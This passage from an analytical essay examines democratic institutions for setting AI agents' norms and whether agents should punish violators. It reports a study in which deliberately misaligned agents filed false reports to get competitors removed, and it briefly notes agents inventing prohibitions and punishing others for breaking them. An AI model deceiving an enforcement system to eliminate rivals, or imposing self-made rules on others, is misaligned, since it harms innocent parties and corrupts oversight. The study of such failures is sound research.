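AI companies have already asked the public for advice, usually without promising to follow it. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) ranks such exercises by how much power the company gives up.

| Level | What the democratic process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; the company decides alone | An ordinary company policy |
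| 1 | Gives advice, which the company interprets | Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI; Meta's Community Forums |
| 2 | Writes a decision that takes effect unless the company vetoes or amends it in a way fixed beforehand | None given |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | None given |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions, and starts automatically when some condition is met | Meta's Oversight Board, on individual posts |
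| 5 | Also decides when and how such processes take place | None given |

In the Anthropic exercise, a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for a model to follow. Anthropic removed duplicates, edited the principles slightly and trained a research model on them. It also used one of them to train a publicly released model. Ovadya and colleagues note that the exercise could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had fixed its criteria for editing and rejecting principles in advance.

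The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about posts on its platforms, has more power than that group had, but Meta did not design it to represent the public. Its broader policy advice is not binding, so that work is only at level 1. Hadfield and her co-authors want a Model Specification Institution to have both binding power and a representative membership, and none of these examples has both.

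Ovadya and colleagues warn that binding a company to a process is risky if the participants are badly informed or easy to manipulate. They would also check whether the public knows about the process, whether outsiders can understand it, and whether anyone is watching to see that the company keeps its promises.

### Trade associations, capture and rival communities

Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for a democratic process is stronger when a decision affects outsiders, when those outsiders can't easily avoid the effects, and when the effects are large enough to justify the effort of running the process. These considerations suggest a limit on what the retailers' association may decide. Its rule against yielding to political pressure restrains its own members and protects suppliers, so few people would have grounds to complain. But if the association decided which suppliers its members'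 agents should boycott, those suppliers would lose business without having had a vote. An agreement among competitors to boycott a supplier can also violate antitrust law.

A government could license and supervise such bodies, as Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed for private companies that regulate AI developers. The government would set the outcomes, and the private regulators would have to keep showing that their methods achieve them. Because developers would choose their regulator, the government would have to prevent the most lenient one from winning all the business.

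The institution could be captured even if its members are chosen fairly. If all the retailers rely on it, an official who wants to ruin a supplier has to influence only one body. Random selection and short terms would make it hard for him to win over the panel in advance. But he might find it easier to influence the permanent staff, who would invite the experts, word the questions and choose the training examples. Publishing these decisions and giving suppliers a right to challenge them would help.

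Communities will also disagree with one another. Hadfield and her co-authors note that people already belong to many groups with their own norms, and that a higher institution limits what each group may do. Under the US Constitution, a religious group may shun members who dress immodestly, but may not physically abuse children. This arrangement works less well across borders. Suppose a retailer's country treats the salesperson's remarks as free speech, but the supplier's country expects businesses to reject anyone who makes them. No court has authority over both communities, so whichever rule the agent follows, it will override one community's norm.

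*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes aligning AI systems with standards that fit their social roles. This would help with norms that purchasing managers share almost everywhere, such as not taking bribes. It would not settle the salesperson's case, because people in the two countries disagree about what a purchasing manager should do.

The case for a single institution also conflicts with the case for several. The theory that Hadfield and her co-authors rely on needs one shared classification, but Steingrüber and Baum warn against aligning AI systems too uniformly, because people need alternatives. A community could keep the compulsory rules few and let agents differ on everything else. Rules about valid court orders and bribery are good candidates for being compulsory.

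### Why agents would have to punish

The institutions described so far only tell an agent how to behave. Hadfield and her co-authors also want agents to punish others who violate the community's norms, for instance by refusing to do business with a company that flouts the law. They argue that if agents don't do this, people will have less reason to comply as they deal with AI agents instead of other humans.

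Suppose a supplier could save 28 a month by ignoring a court order on product safety. It earns 5 a month from each of ten retailers, all of which would stop buying from it if it did. It would lose 50 a month, so it obeys. Then five of the retailers hand purchasing to AI agents that consider only price and quality. The supplier would now lose only 25 a month, so ignoring the order becomes profitable, even though the law and the five remaining human buyers haven't changed.

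This is a good argument, but it supports something weaker than a general duty to punish. The purchasing agent that refuses to drop the official's opponent is only declining to take part in a wrong, not punishing anyone. It would be punishment if, for example, other companies' agents refused to sell to a retailer that had given in to the official. Hadfield and her co-authors value that kind of pressure because they think democracies are safer when people penalise those who go along with unlawful decrees. But punishing others requires an agent to judge their conduct, usually with less information than it has about its own.

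### Wrongful exclusion at scale

Suppose AI agents decide a million times a day whether to refuse to deal with someone, each time about a different person or firm, and 1% of those decisions are wrong. If nearly everyone is innocent, the agents would wrongly exclude about 10,000 people or firms a day.

This is worse because real violations are rare. If one in a thousand of those people and firms is a violator, the agents exclude 990 of the 1,000 violators, but also 9,990 of the 999,000 who have done nothing wrong. About 91% of those they exclude are innocent, even though each agent is right 99% of the time.

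The damage also depends on whether the agents make the same mistakes. If 20,000 innocent suppliers each sell to the same 50 retailers, the agents again make a million decisions.

| | Agents err independently | Agents share one model and one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Average customers lost per supplier | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Suppliers that lose all 50 customers | Almost certainly none | 200 |

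Unlike a supplier that loses one customer, the 200 suppliers in the right-hand column have no other buyer to turn to. Yet each retailer sees its refusal as a single minor purchasing decision.

One percent may also be optimistic, because even the best model in NormGym often misread the café's norms. NormGym scores can't be converted into a rate of false accusations, and judging whether somebody has defied a court order is much easier than discovering a silly rule. But an agent that invents a prohibition for itself may also punish others for breaking it.

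### Due process and dissent

A court tells the accused what the charge is and hears a defence, but informal punishment often does neither. Wynn and colleagues note that online communities often remove people without explaining why. If 30 AI agents stop ordering from a supplier, it may not know that they are punishing it, let alone for what. Human buyers can also leave without explanation, but the supplier can usually reach at least one of them by phone.

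The duty to punish could also discourage agents from treating the accused fairly. If the community expects everyone to punish violators, a retailer that keeps buying from an accused supplier until a court has ruled may look like a violator itself, and its trading partners might drop it. A cautious agent would join the boycott before the ruling, regardless of how it assessed the evidence.

Dissenters depend on people who decline to punish them. A grocer might open on Sundays in defiance of a local law she considers outdated. If 20 of her 100 suppliers sympathise and keep delivering, she can stay open while she argues for a change. If all 100 use AI agents that enforce the law, her shelves will be empty within a week, and her neighbours may never find out that they would have liked shopping on Sundays.

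Successful enforcement also doesn't show that a norm deserves support. Wynn and colleagues cite work by Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd for the claim that group enforcement can stabilise almost any arbitrary rule. As a partial safeguard, Hadfield and her co-authors say that agents should not pressure business partners over their political party or promote partisan norms that lack a broader consensus. But this doesn't cover the grocer, because the norm she is breaking isn't partisan. Most people in the town may support the law, and she is trying to change their minds.

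A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems. Agents could refuse to deal with a firm only after a court or another public body has ruled against it and any appeal is over. They would have to tell the firm which ruling they were acting on and resume trading once it complied. If the supplier in the safety case ignored the ruling, it would still lose all ten customers, so the main argument for punishment by agents would still apply.

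The narrower duty does not cover legal breaches of democratic norms, such as a retailer's decision to drop a supplier as a favour to the official. An agent could report this to the people it works for and ask whether they still want to do business with that retailer. Some would not bother to answer, and the retailer would face less pressure than if every agent punished it automatically. That is a real drawback, but a community that accepts it lets people decide on the most contestable punishments.

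### When agents report one another

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested what happens when AI agents can get one another punished. They ran three simulations of 15 rounds each. In one, agents marketed products on social media and competed for users' votes. In another, agents ran rival chatbots. In the third, agents fished in a shared lake, where overfishing could ruin everyone. Ye and Steinhardt told the agents the norms, such as a ban on deceptive claims, and let them report violators. At first, a single report removed an agent for the rest of the simulation.

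Half of the agents in each simulation were well behaved. In the main version, the other half ran on a model that the researchers had trained further on bad advice and insecure code, unrelated to marketing or fishing. These agents broke the norms more often. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, they also filed false reports against their competitors. Some wrote in their reasoning that they were doing this to get rid of rivals, and the well-behaved agents disappeared almost as fast as the badly behaved ones.

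In the fishing simulation, the same kind of bad agent filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to self-interest. A marketing agent benefits from removing any rival, whereas a fishing agent gains most from removing those that overfish. Suppliers competing for a retailer's orders are more like the marketing agents, and the supplier in the earlier example likewise offered to make a false report about a competitor.

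These results matter for the argument for punishment, because the threat of removal gives an agent a reason to comply only if complying makes removal less likely. If a violator has a 60% chance of removal and a compliant agent has a 55% chance, complying lowers the risk by only five percentage points, so even frequent punishment can deter very little.

Ye and Steinhardt then tried four ways of handling reports more carefully:

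- *Checking* has a small language model examine each report, and removes the target only if it confirms a violation.
- *Backfire* also removes the reporter if the report turns out to be false.
- *Reputation* gives more weight to agents whose earlier reports were accurate, and checks a report only when there is enough weight behind the accusations.
- *Escalating reputation* does the same, but each further false report costs the reporter more than the last.

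The table shows how well each method separated violators from compliant agents in the main version. Removing agents at random would score 1, and higher scores are better.

| Method | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Checking | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Reputation | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Escalating reputation | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

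Backfire did worse than chance in the chatbot simulation. It treats an honest but mistaken report like a malicious one, so it also removes good agents that try to help. It did much better in several versions where the researchers prompted the bad agents to misuse the reports. Escalating reputation came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent, so it is the safest choice when the kind of bad agent is unknown.

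Escalating penalties lower the reputation of an agent that repeatedly files false reports much more than fixed penalties do. With v accurate and f false reports, an agent's ordinary reputation is (2 + v) / (3 + v + f), so every agent starts at 2/3. An agent that files ten accurate reports and ten false ones still has 12/23, or about 52%, and can continue at that ratio indefinitely without falling below 50%. In the escalating version, the first false report counts as k false reports, the second as 2k, and so on. With k = 3, the same agent's ten false reports count as 165, and its reputation falls to 12/178, or about 7%.

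The experiment shows that the details of enforcement matter a lot, but not how often agents would abuse it in practice, because half of the agents were bad by design and removal was the only penalty. The researchers also used a language model to decide which agents had really broken a norm. Its judgments matched those of a more expensive model for 81 to 89% of the agents, but it tended to miss violations that the other model caught. Some reports that the researchers counted as false may therefore have been accurate.

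The agents also did not have to work out the norms for themselves. In a real market, an honest agent that misread a norm could file many mistaken reports, and the escalating penalty would stop it from reporting, as it would a dishonest agent.

### Should agents be better than people?

Hadfield and her co-authors want AI agents to "behave like human agents" in how they read and respond to a community's norms. In a 2025 talk, Hadfield also argued that the right model for aligning AI is the way human societies get self-interested people to act for the good of others.

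One can argue from this view that aiming higher may not be feasible, because people disagree about what a better standard would be and developers would have only their own opinions to train towards. It may also be undesirable, because agents that held a town to a higher morality than its own would take decisions away from the residents. Hadfield and her co-authors say that, at a minimum, agents should not displace people's power to determine their own norms.

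Lazar thinks that "we also shouldn't let human limitations bound our ambition for AI systems". He is replying to the objection that it is unfair to demand coherent moral judgments from a model when people are so often incoherent. Human incoherence is tolerable, he argues, because institutions hold people to account, others correct them informally, and most have a reasonable moral psychology. AI agents may lack some of these supports, so their judgment has to be more reliable. He also holds that very powerful systems should have to justify what they do in terms of public reason, a duty that few people face in daily life.

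Much of this disagreement disappears if we distinguish which norms an agent follows from how reliably it follows them. An agent can let the town choose all the norms and still follow them more reliably than any resident does.

Keeping democracy stable even seems to require this extra reliability. Suppose each of 50 human managers has a 30% chance of giving in to the official. About 15 will drop the supplier, and he will probably survive on the other 35. Now suppose all 50 retailers use the same agent, which is as likely to give in as one manager and treats them all alike. The supplier then has a 30% chance of losing every customer, so he is much less safe than he was with human managers. To bring that risk down to 1%, the agent must be 30 times less likely to give in than a typical manager.

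Public reason need not impose a higher morality on the town either, since it mainly limits which reasons can justify the use of power. That limit matters little when an agent picks the cheaper of two cardboard boxes, but it matters a lot when agents with a shared model can put a supplier out of business. The supplier can check, dispute or act on a reason like "A court has ordered you to recall this product, and you have not done so." If the agent can only say that others tend to disapprove of people like him, it should keep buying from him.
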